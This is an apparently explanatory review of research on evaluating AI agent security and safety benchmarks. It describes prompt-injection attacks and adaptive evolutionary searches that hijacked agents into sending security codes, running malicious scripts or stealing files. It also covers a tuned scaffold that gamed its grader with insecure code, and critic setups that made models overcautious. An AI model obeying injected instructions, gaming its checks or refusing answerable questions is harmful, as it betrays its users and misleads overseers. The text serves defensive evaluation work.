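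Other work also suggests that the choice of attacker model can distort a safety score. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that a model can accurately diagnose why an attack on it failed but refuse to write a stronger one. A low ASR may then partly reflect the attacker's refusals. *T-MAP* attributes some of its success to the weak safety training of its attacker model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

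The single attempt also favors AHA over some of its rivals. Methods such as T-MAP improve an attack using feedback from failed attempts, but here they had to stop before the test task was revealed. The test therefore measures how well findings carry over to new tasks, not how many weaknesses each method could find with further searching. AHA ran fewer practice attacks than any rival (1,228 in total, compared with 1,743 for AutoRISE), but that count excludes the model calls it used for explanations and reviews.

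AHA compares least well with the published attacks, which beat every rival on average and succeeded 252 times out of 588 on DTap, compared with 248 for AHA. The DTap attacks had a big advantage because a program had optimised each one for its own goal against a stand-in agent, and people had then reviewed it. AHA had to write an attack for a task it had never seen, so nearly matching them is a good result. Still, a tester who already had those attacks would have gained nothing on DTap by running AHA. On AgentDyn, the published cases all use one generic form of injected message, which is a much easier baseline to beat.

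Mao and colleagues conclude that a confirmed explanation is "a stronger reusable artifact than a stored attack". The DTap result doesn't support this where good stored attacks exist. Better evidence comes from a version of AHA that kept any successful attack without checking whether it had worked for the predicted reason. Its ASR was lower than full AHA's in all 18 settings, by 13.4 points on average.

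The explanations also carried over to other models, though unevenly. On AgentHazard in Claude Code, concepts found on one model were on average 88% as successful on a second model as the second model's own concepts. Concepts from DeepSeek succeeded 86.7% of the time on MiniMax, compared with 75.6% for MiniMax's own, but concepts from MiniMax succeeded only 43.3% of the time on Kimi, compared with 71.1% for Kimi's own. Moving to a different kind of task was sometimes harder. Concepts from DTap succeeded 53.7% of the time on AgentHazard but only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn.

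### When the attacker overfits

A red-teaming search can learn tricks that work only on its practice tasks. Its score on those tasks then stays high while its attacks fail elsewhere, so a tester who trusted the score would wrongly think the search had found general weaknesses.

Mao and colleagues show this by removing the critic. With MiniMax in Claude Code on AgentHazard, the success rate during practice fell only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%. On the held-out tasks it fell from 75.6% to 57.8%, a difference of 16 of the 90 tasks. The number of concepts that worked on at least one held-out task fell from ten to seven. A tester could not have told from the practice scores that the concepts developed without the critic were so much worse.

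This was the largest drop in any of the 18 settings. Removing the critic lowered the held-out ASR in 13 settings, made no difference in two and raised it in three, and the average drop was 5.8 points. Nearly all the large drops were on AgentHazard. Mao and colleagues give the practice score without the critic only for this setting, so the contrast shows that an attacker can overfit unnoticed, but not that this usually happens.

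Confirming a concept repeatedly had a smaller effect than checking why it succeeded. When AHA kept each concept after its first success instead of waiting for three confirmations, the held-out ASR fell by 3.9 points on average.

In another example, AutoRISE's best program against MiniMax in Claude Code on AgentHazard succeeded on 100% of its practice tasks, which ended the search after only 38 attacks. It succeeded 58.9% of the time on the held-out tasks. AutoRISE's practice scores are all multiples of one-eighth, so each program probably faced only eight tasks at a time. With so few tasks, the highest-scoring program likely owes part of its score to luck.

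AHA's own average success rate also fell from practice to held-out tasks on two of the three test sets, from 37% to 23% on AgentDyn and from 50% to 42% on DTap. On AgentHazard, it rose from about 73% to 76%. The practice figures include early attacks that failed before AHA had any good concepts, so the real drops are probably larger.

The held-out tasks were also quite similar to the practice tasks. In AgentDyn's shopping suite, 20 cases share each attack goal and only 18 were held out in total, so every held-out goal must also appear among the practice cases. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains a red-teaming model through self-play, sets a harder test by holding out entire scenarios and classes of attack. AHA might score lower on a split like that.

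### Repairing the named conditions

Developers should also be able to use an explanation to decide what to fix. Mao and colleagues sorted the concepts into eight families and wrote one repair for each of the seven that appeared in the AgentHazard attacks. The repair for false claims of authorisation requires permission from the system's operator before a privileged action. The repair for harm split across steps compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with what the task allows.

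They then replayed the same AgentHazard attacks against the repaired agents. With all the repairs, the ASR fell from 76.1% to 35.0%. By comparison, a general-purpose guard model that screens incoming messages reduced it to 49.4%, and a system prompt telling the agent to refuse harmful requests and verify authorisation reduced it to 62.4%.

The repairs worked better for some attack families than others. With DeepSeek, the repair for harm split across steps cut the success rate of those attacks from 89% to 33%. The repair for harmful requests presented as fiction cut their success rate only from 79% to 58%. This may be because a program can check the combined effect of several actions, while a fictional framing is harder to define.

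The comparison gives the repairs an advantage over the guard model. Mao and colleagues designed the repairs around the same kinds of weakness that the attacks exploited, and the repairs used the operator's rules about what each task allowed, which the guard model didn't have. The test also measured only how often attacks succeeded, not how many ordinary tasks the repaired agents could still finish.

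Most importantly, the repaired agents faced the same attacks as before. A 41-point drop shows that the repairs stop many of the attacks AHA had already written. To find out whether the repairs remove the weaknesses, testers would have to run AHA again on the repaired agents and let it search for new attacks.

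## AgentDojo: defences scored on fixed attacks and then on adaptive ones

Mao and colleagues tested the repairs only against attacks written before the repairs existed. Many developers have tested defences against prompt injection in the same way, often on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, and reported that almost no attacks got through. When other researchers adapted the attacks to each defence, most of the defences they tested failed more than 90% of the time. Defences built by automated search have a related weakness, because the search can overfit to the tasks and attacks used in it.

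### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings in which an agent works for a user. Each setting has its own tools, ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. In one case, the user might ask about the day's appointments while a calendar entry written by someone else tells the agent to send a security code to an outside address. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal:

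| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, a short program checks the simulated accounts, for instance to see whether the agent sent the email. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to a language-model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

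AgentDojo reports usefulness and security separately. Usefulness has two measures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Security is measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A single combined score would not show whether an agent had become more secure by completing fewer tasks.

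An agent can also appear secure because it is too incompetent to carry out an attack. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to have higher ASRs. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weaker models often fail to achieve the attacker's goal even when the injection works. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent can achieve it.

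No model completed more than 66% of the user tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and an injection detector lowered the attack success rate to 8%. The main attack was a single message template that told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack, and designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks aimed at a particular defence.

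### Attacks written for the target

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested adaptive attacks on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's own attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the Workspace tasks and then tested them on held-out Workspace tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

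The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they did not depend on details of the Workspace tasks. This matters because a real attacker may get only one chance to put a message in front of the victim's agent, but can practise on another copy first and send the message once it works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. Against adaptive attacks, most had ASRs above 90%. The defences were of four kinds:

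- Prompting: Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt found by optimisation.
- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to screen text.
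- Hidden checks: Data Sentinel and MELON run a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that happen anyway.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of these defences on 80 AgentDojo cases, using an evolutionary search. An attacking model wrote injections, a second model rated from 1 to 10 how close each came to success, and a MAP-Elites archive kept strong and varied candidates. The attacker could try up to 800 injections per case. It had access to the agent's output and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score.

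The table gives the results for two models, in percent. "Tasks" is the share of user tasks completed, "fixed" is the ASR of AgentDojo's standard message template, and "adaptive" is the ASR of the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks | Fixed | Adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: tasks | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 72 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 76 | 0 | 47 |
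| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 75 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 77 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 56 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 42 | 0 | 81 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 66 | 0 | 71 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 54 | 0 | 49 |

The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is itself a trained model. Its developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search reached 96%.

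The fixed attack cannot be used to compare defences on GPT-5 Mini, because it never succeeds even without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences to GPT-5 Mini could truthfully report an ASR of 0% that was not due to the defence.

PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate under adaptive attacks on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without the filter. Protect AI reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks. This trade-off is visible because AgentDojo scores task completion and attack success separately.

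Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences don't make a model more robust. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini the adaptive ASR was 75% without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, a difference of about 22 of the 80 cases. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The gap could still shrink with more searches per case, since they ran only one and found that results varied a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

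The table also doesn't separate the benefit of tailoring the message from the benefit of more tries. The adaptive attacker could do the first and had up to 800 tries, while the fixed attack had one template. When the adaptive attacker succeeded, the median number of tries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Knowing the defence also helped. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR against MELON was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when it knew exactly how MELON works.

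Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, which includes CaMeL. These defences plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, so an injection can't change the plan, and most of the chosen attacks would have failed automatically. The study therefore doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. However, an agent that plans in advance can't handle tasks that depend on what it reads along the way.

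### What repeated tries do

If an attack has a chance p of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and 25 tries, this is 1 − 0.95^25 = 0.72, or 72%.

That calculation assumes that every task is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half the tasks have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none. The average per try is still 5%, but the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeds at least once in 25 tries is

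0.5 × (1 − 0.9^25) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.46

or 46%. For a given average, uneven vulnerability always lowers the result, because extra tries are wasted on tasks where the attack has little or no chance, or has already worked. The average success rate per try is therefore not enough to predict what a persistent attacker will achieve.

CAISI tested five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom, and repeated each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every case had a 57% chance per try, 25 tries would have broken practically all of them, so about a fifth of the cases must have been much more resistant. Those cases may still have been breakable, since a case with an 11% chance per try would survive 25 tries about 5% of the time.

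The average also combines harms of very different severity. CAISI found that the agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The agent stole large amounts of data less often, but a low success rate for that attack could still matter more than a high success rate for making the agent send the harmless email.

A defence can also look better when scored by attempt than by scenario. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in Gray Swan's adaptive attacks on coding agents, detectors for injected instructions reduced the rate of successful attempts by 78% but the number of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once by only 42%.

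Pooling the results of many attackers makes the difference larger. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The human result combines many people's attempts, though, and the best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

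The crowd counts as having beaten a defence if even one submission succeeds. By that standard, MELON was beaten in one challenge, although only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode with MELON, compared with 11.1% against the same model without a defence.

The share of submissions that succeed can also be misleading. In a different challenge, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). The competition rewarded the shortest successful attack, so participants had a reason to keep resubmitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked. This could easily raise the success rate even if the agent was no weaker.

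In a larger competition run by Gray Swan, participants hijacked each of the 13 leading models tested at least once. The goal was to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other laboratories helped design the competition. By Gray Swan's count, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks (Dziemian, 2026), or about 21,000 per model if the attacks were spread evenly. At that number, a model that failed on only one in 7,000 attacks would still have had a 95% chance of failing at least once, so the models could still differ greatly in security even though all of them failed.

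CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often transferred to weaker ones, but attacks were less likely to transfer in the other direction. A developer who tests a robust model only with attacks that worked on weaker models will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

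To interpret an ASR for prompt injection, a reader needs to know who the attacker was, how many tries it had and how the testers pooled the results. The testers should report whether the attacker could revise its attacks, what it knew about the defence and what feedback it received. They should count practice as well as tries at the test case, because the 81% in CAISI's first test came from attacks that people had already refined on other tasks. They should also say whether they counted successful attempts, cases broken at least once, or cases that any of several attackers broke. Publishing the number of successes in each case would let readers work out more than one of these figures.

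### Tuning a scaffold to its test

A developer can also search automatically for a safer scaffold, as AgentBreeder's blue mode did. Such a search may overfit its practice tasks, just as an automated attacker can.

*Harmony Harness* is a useful example, although its agents write secure code and don't face prompt injection. In its main benchmark, SecRepoBench, an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. A solution counts only if it passes the functional tests and blocks a known exploit. The search used 30 tasks, and the final evaluation used 60 others, half involving crash types from the search and half involving new types.

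The simplest version rewrote the whole scaffold as one block. The modular version edited tools, skills and control logic separately and stored general improvements apart from benchmark-specific ones. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved both correctly and securely.

| Scaffold | Familiar crash types | New crash types | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 50.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
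| Rewritten as one block | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Modular, tools only | 46.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Modular, skills and logic only | 50.0 | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| Modular, all parts | 60.0 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| Modular, with a new plan for each task | 86.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 |

The one-block scaffold did worse than the scaffold it started from, but the drop from 43.3 to 35.0 is about five of the 60 tasks and could be chance. The gap between 35.0 and 58.3 is about 14 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

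The modular design may not explain the whole difference, because elsewhere the paper gives the same 35.0 as the score of a version without feedback from the running environment. The 58.3 is also the best of three generations, whose winners scored 50.0, 58.3 and 56.7. Other searches that rewrote the scaffold as one block scored between 43.3 and 50.0 on the held-out tasks, so this kind of rewriting seems to bring little lasting benefit but doesn't always do harm.

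Comparing practice and held-out scores gives stronger evidence of overfitting. One rival method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised the share of exploits blocked by 20 points on its practice tasks but did not raise it on new crash types. Several of its scaffolds had hard-coded the bugs common in the practice set, and one treated every task as the same kind of memory error. The full version of *Harmony Harness* kept more of its improvement, but that still fell from 36.6 points in practice to 20.0 on new crash types.

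In another experiment, the program that edited the scaffold could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any change that didn't reduce the number of working solutions. The tuned scaffold scored perfectly on the 30 practice tasks, up from 46.7 before tuning, but inspection showed that the resulting code was not secure. The grader ran real tests and exploits and used no language model, so fixed checks like AgentDojo's don't prevent this kind of gaming either.

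### Evolving a defence against changing attacks

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for defences against prompt injection while letting the attacks evolve too. They used AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to follow some helpful instructions from outside sources. GPT-4o mini ran inside the scaffolds, and GPT-5 wrote the changes to them.

The search had three stages:

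1. GPT-5 evolved scaffolds against AgentDyn's standard attacks.
2. It evolved new injections against scaffolds that had been both useful and secure, and kept an injection only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal and still finished the user's task.
3. It resumed evolving scaffolds, now scoring them on the new injections as well.

A scaffold could become a parent only if it kept at least 80% of the original scaffold's successes on every measure of usefulness. For example, the original completed 27 of 60 user tasks without an attack, so a parent had to complete at least 22. This rule excluded scaffolds that became safe by refusing to work, a problem that AgentBreeder's developers had to fix by hand.

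The program also allowed for luck when choosing parents. For each scaffold and each measure, with s successes in n cases, it drew a random value from the distribution

Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)

and chose a parent from the Pareto front of the drawn values. A score of 28 out of 60 produces draws that typically vary by about six points either way, so a scaffold that was one or two tasks behind still had a good chance of selection.

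The table compares the chosen scaffold with some existing defences, all running on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack (of 60) | User tasks completed under attack (of 560) | Successful attacks (of 560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 27 | 202 | 282 |
| Spotlighting | 25 | 211 | 263 |
| ROPE | 18 | 166 | 24 |
| AgentWatcher | 23 | 53 | 0 |
| MELON | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
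| Evolved scaffold | 28 | 219 | 17 |

The evolved scaffold lowered the ASR from 50.4% to 3.0% without reducing the number of user tasks completed. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no user tasks, which shows that planning in advance can prevent an agent from completing tasks that depend on outside instructions. Ranking the defences by ASR alone would tie CaMeL with AgentWatcher for first place.

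The comparison favours the evolved scaffold, however, because the search chose it using the same 560 cases. Wang and colleagues held out no tasks or attacker goals, so the 3.0% does not measure performance on unseen cases. They did check the chosen code for benchmark names and copied attack text, which should catch crude memorisation but not subtler overfitting.

To test whether the evolving attacks helped, they ran a second search from the same starting point and with the same budget, but without the new injections. The search with the injections found four sufficiently useful scaffolds with ASRs of 5.7% or less, and the other search found one. Among scaffolds at least as useful as the chosen one, the lowest ASR was 3.0% with the injections and 26.1% without them. This second comparison favours the search with the injections, because that search produced the chosen scaffold. The new injections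 probably helped, but a single pair of searches is weak evidence.

The closest thing to a held-out result is a test on another model. Without further tuning, an evolved scaffold lowered the ASR of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 32.1% to 0.9%, and the agent completed slightly more user tasks under attack. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't depend on quirks of GPT-4o mini. But the test reused the same tasks and attacks, so it doesn't show that the defence would work on new ones.

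The same scaffold did much worse against the evolved injections. On Qwen, 15 of 82 succeeded (18.3%), compared with 58 of 82 against the original scaffold. The defence still helps, but its ASR is about twenty times as high as on the standard attacks, even though the search had already used these 82 injections. Wang and colleagues ran only one round of attack evolution, before they had found the final scaffold, so no attacker has yet had the chance to adapt to the finished defence the way the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* did.

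## Safety Under Scaffolding: the same test items run through four setups

AgentBreeder and *Evolution Under Fire* searched for scaffolds and compared the ones they selected with a baseline. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study by David Gringras of Harvard University, fixed four setups in advance and ran the same questions through each, without an attacker. Two scaffolds barely changed the average safety score. A third, which splits each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points. Much of that drop probably occurred because the scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, rather than because the models became less safe.

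Gringras pre-registered the study by publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. This practice is routine in clinical trials and stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis produces the most appealing result. Several predictions failed. For example, Gringras expected scaffolds to have no effect on TruthfulQA scores, but those scores dropped the most.

### Four setups and four kinds of question

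The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in the versions available in February 2026. Each answered in four setups:

- Direct: the model gets the question in a single call.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds. It has a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt.
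- Critic: one copy of the model answers, and another checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy can revise its answer twice.
- Map-reduce: one call splits the question into sub-questions, up to three "workers" answer them separately, and a final call combines the results. The final call also sees the original question.

The questions came from existing benchmarks. BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias by asking about people in short passages. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. TruthfulQA (817 items) offers a true answer alongside common misconceptions. Of the 500 refusal prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, the model should answer the 375 harmless ones and decline the 125 harmful ones. In the 500 sycophancy items, a user describes their views and asks for an opinion, and the safe response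 doesn't simply agree with the user.

This produced 60,112 scored answers. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the replies to the refusal prompts. Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy answers because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.

### A difference too small to matter

A study that finds no statistically significant difference between two setups may just have too few answers to detect one. To claim that the setups are equivalent, a researcher has to show that any difference is smaller than some margin. Gringras set the margin at 2 points in advance. If d is the change in the safety rate, the test has to reject both of these possibilities:

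d ≤ −2
d ≥ +2

In practice, this means that the 90% confidence interval for d must lie entirely between −2 and +2.

ReAct and the critic both passed. Each lowered the pooled rate by about 0.8 points, from 75.9% to 75.1% and 75.0% respectively. Both changes were statistically significant because about 15,000 answers per setup are enough to detect a difference too small to matter. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, far outside the margin.

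The pooled rates hide larger changes on individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Direct (% safe) | ReAct (change) | Critic (change) | Map-reduce (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8 | about 0 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Refusal prompts | 74.5 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +8.4 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| All answers | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The critic passed the equivalence test largely because a loss on BBQ offset gains elsewhere. Someone who deployed it to reduce bias would care much more about the 7.6-point loss on BBQ than the 0.8-point pooled change. The pooled drop for map-reduce also depends on the number of questions in each benchmark. If all four benchmarks counted equally, it would be about 4.7 points instead of 7.3.

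Much of the critic's loss on BBQ looks like excess caution. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. A further experiment, which ran 300 BBQ items through a chain of four calls on all six models, suggests that the critic's instructions are responsible. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points with neutral instructions, but instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered it in every model, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). On questions with a clear answer, the share of "can't tell" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. These responses are wrong but not biased, so a lower BBQ score doesn't always mean more bias. A similar instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, which is consistent with the critic's gain on that benchmark.

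### Where the answer options went

Gringras recorded what each call received to find out why map-reduce did so badly. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the questions had answer options. The final call received the options in all 75 cases, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts contained any.

Suppose a BBQ passage mentions Robert and Margaret, and the options are "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable". If a map-reduce worker is asked only which of the two seems more forgetful, it no longer has the third option to remind it that the passage may not contain the answer. If the worker picks Robert, the final call receives that confident answer along with the "Not answerable" option. With DeepSeek, the share of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ items rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

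Gringras then gave the workers the options, with a note to consider them, and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. "Recovered" is the share of the map-reduce loss that this change reversed.

| Model | Direct (safe of 200) | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
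| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The figures for single models are rough; GPT-5.2's interval, for example, runs from 4% to 67%. The added note may also have helped, so the options themselves may not account for all of the 60%. Still, the missing options are the best available explanation for most of the loss on these two benchmarks. Longer reasoning does not explain it. On a similar set of items, the models' scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points when they reasoned step by step without splitting the question, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

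The remaining loss could come from the splitting itself. A question about a common misconception may be easy to answer whole but become misleading when it is split up, though the study didn't test this directly.

### Multiple choice and open answers

If removing the options from some prompts can change a safety score, asking the whole question without options might change it too. Gringras tested this on five models with 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Two of the question sets measure knowledge rather than safety and serve as controls.

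| Question set | Items | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The models looked safer on all three safety benchmarks, and less knowledgeable on MMLU, when the questions were open-ended rather than multiple-choice. One plausible reason for the sycophancy gap is that a multiple-choice question shows the model the answer the user wants to hear, while an open-ended question makes it write its own answer.

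The format can also change which model looks safer. On the multiple-choice sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 gave the safe answer 57.1% of the time and Opus 42.1%. On the open-ended versions, Opus led 75.0% to 60.0%. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 blog post about the study, Gringras reports having found no mention of the test format in any of the major model cards reviewed for the post.

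However, the two formats also had different scorers. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap could come from a lenient judge. According to the post, the two controls make this unlikely because a generally lenient judge would have raised those scores too. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the set of facts about AI has only ten items and an interval of −16 to +15 points. The judge also had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on some and not others. The October 2026 version of the paper acknowledges that the controls can't rule this out.

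The BBQ result shows how much the scoring can matter. The first version of the paper, from March, gave a multiple-choice score of 83.0%, which was 16.2 points below the open-ended score. By October the gap had shrunk to 4.8 points. Both versions gave the same open-ended score, 99.2%, and the same multiple-choice score on questions with a clear answer, 91.1%. The whole revision must therefore come from multiple-choice answers to the ambiguous questions, where the score rose from roughly 76% to 97%. The March version attributed most of the gap to multiple choice discouraging models from admitting uncertainty, but the revised scores leave little for that to explain.

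The post also concludes that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", based partly on a comparison in which map-reduce made almost no difference once the format was fixed. But every worker in that experiment saw the full question, so the comparison can't show what splitting the question does. The test that restored the options is better evidence, and it supports the narrower conclusion that missing options caused much of the loss in most of the models.

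### The same scaffold moved two models in opposite directions

On the sycophancy items, map-reduce changed the pooled rate of safe answers by only 0.4 points. The individual models moved much more:

| Model | Direct (% not sycophantic) | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
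| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

Under map-reduce, Opus fell from first place to third, and Llama went from a distant last to nearly level with Opus. The five models' scores spanned 38 points in the direct setup and 16 under map-reduce, so the scaffold brought their scores closer together in this test. A developer who knew only the average would expect no change and would be badly wrong about two of the five models.

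Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions, some of which repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. When the sub-questions mentioned at least one of these, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they mentioned none. Opus included such details in 50.4% of cases and Llama in only 25.8%. Splitting the question may have helped Llama by hiding the user's views from the workers, while Opus passed them on more often. But Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results, and the items that led a model to repeat the user's politics may also have been the most likely to produce agreement. A controlled test would be to remove those details from the sub-questions and check whether the answers change.

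### Why scaffolds explain only 0.5% of the variance

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the answers each part of the experiment explained. The benchmark explained 15.1% and the scaffold only 0.5%. Scaffolds can still matter, since the same data include a drop of 7.3 points.

The share is small because the total includes all the variation among single answers, each of which is either safe (1) or unsafe (0). If a proportion p of answers are safe, their variance is p(1 − p). The four setups averaged 73.65%, so the variance is

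0.7365 × 0.2635 = 0.194

The variance among the four setups is the average squared distance of their rates from that mean. With rates of 75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6, this is

(2.25² + 1.45² + 1.35² + 5.05²) / 4 = 8.6 squared percentage points

or about 0.0009 when the rates are written as proportions. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.194 gives a little under 0.5%, close to the published figure.

Even a disastrous scaffold would cause only a modest share of the variance on this measure. If map-reduce had scored 37.5%, half the critic's score, scaffolds would explain only about 12% of the variance. The share also depends on which scaffolds the researcher includes. Without map-reduce, it would fall below 0.01%.

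The 25.2% that Chen and colleagues reported for agents in OpenART is a share of the variation among average rates, not among single runs. In a similar calculation with Gringras's averages, scaffolds account for about 29% of the variation for the five models that answered all four benchmarks. Adding Gemini lowers that share to about 10%. Gemini's average leaves out the sycophancy items, on which the other models scored worst, so Gemini looks safer than the rest and the variation between models increases.

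So the same data can yield 0.5%, 10% or 29%, and comparing the 0.5% with OpenART's 25.2% would wrongly suggest that scaffolds matter fifty times as much in OpenART. Even if the calculations matched, the studies wouldn't be comparable, because OpenART's agents were under attack. For a deployment decision, the change in points for the model and scaffold being considered is more useful than any of these shares.

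### When the scorer makes the finding

Gringras became interested in test conditions after reading about a joint exercise by government AI testers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* recounts that all three ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the differences to how they extracted answers from the output and how long they let the output run.

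Gringras's own study had similar problems. An early version scored the refusal prompts by keyword, although the pre-registered plan specified a language-model judge. Keyword scoring can misclassify a long explanation of a refusal as partial compliance, and scaffolds tend to produce long explanations. The keyword scores agreed poorly with the judge's (κ = 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

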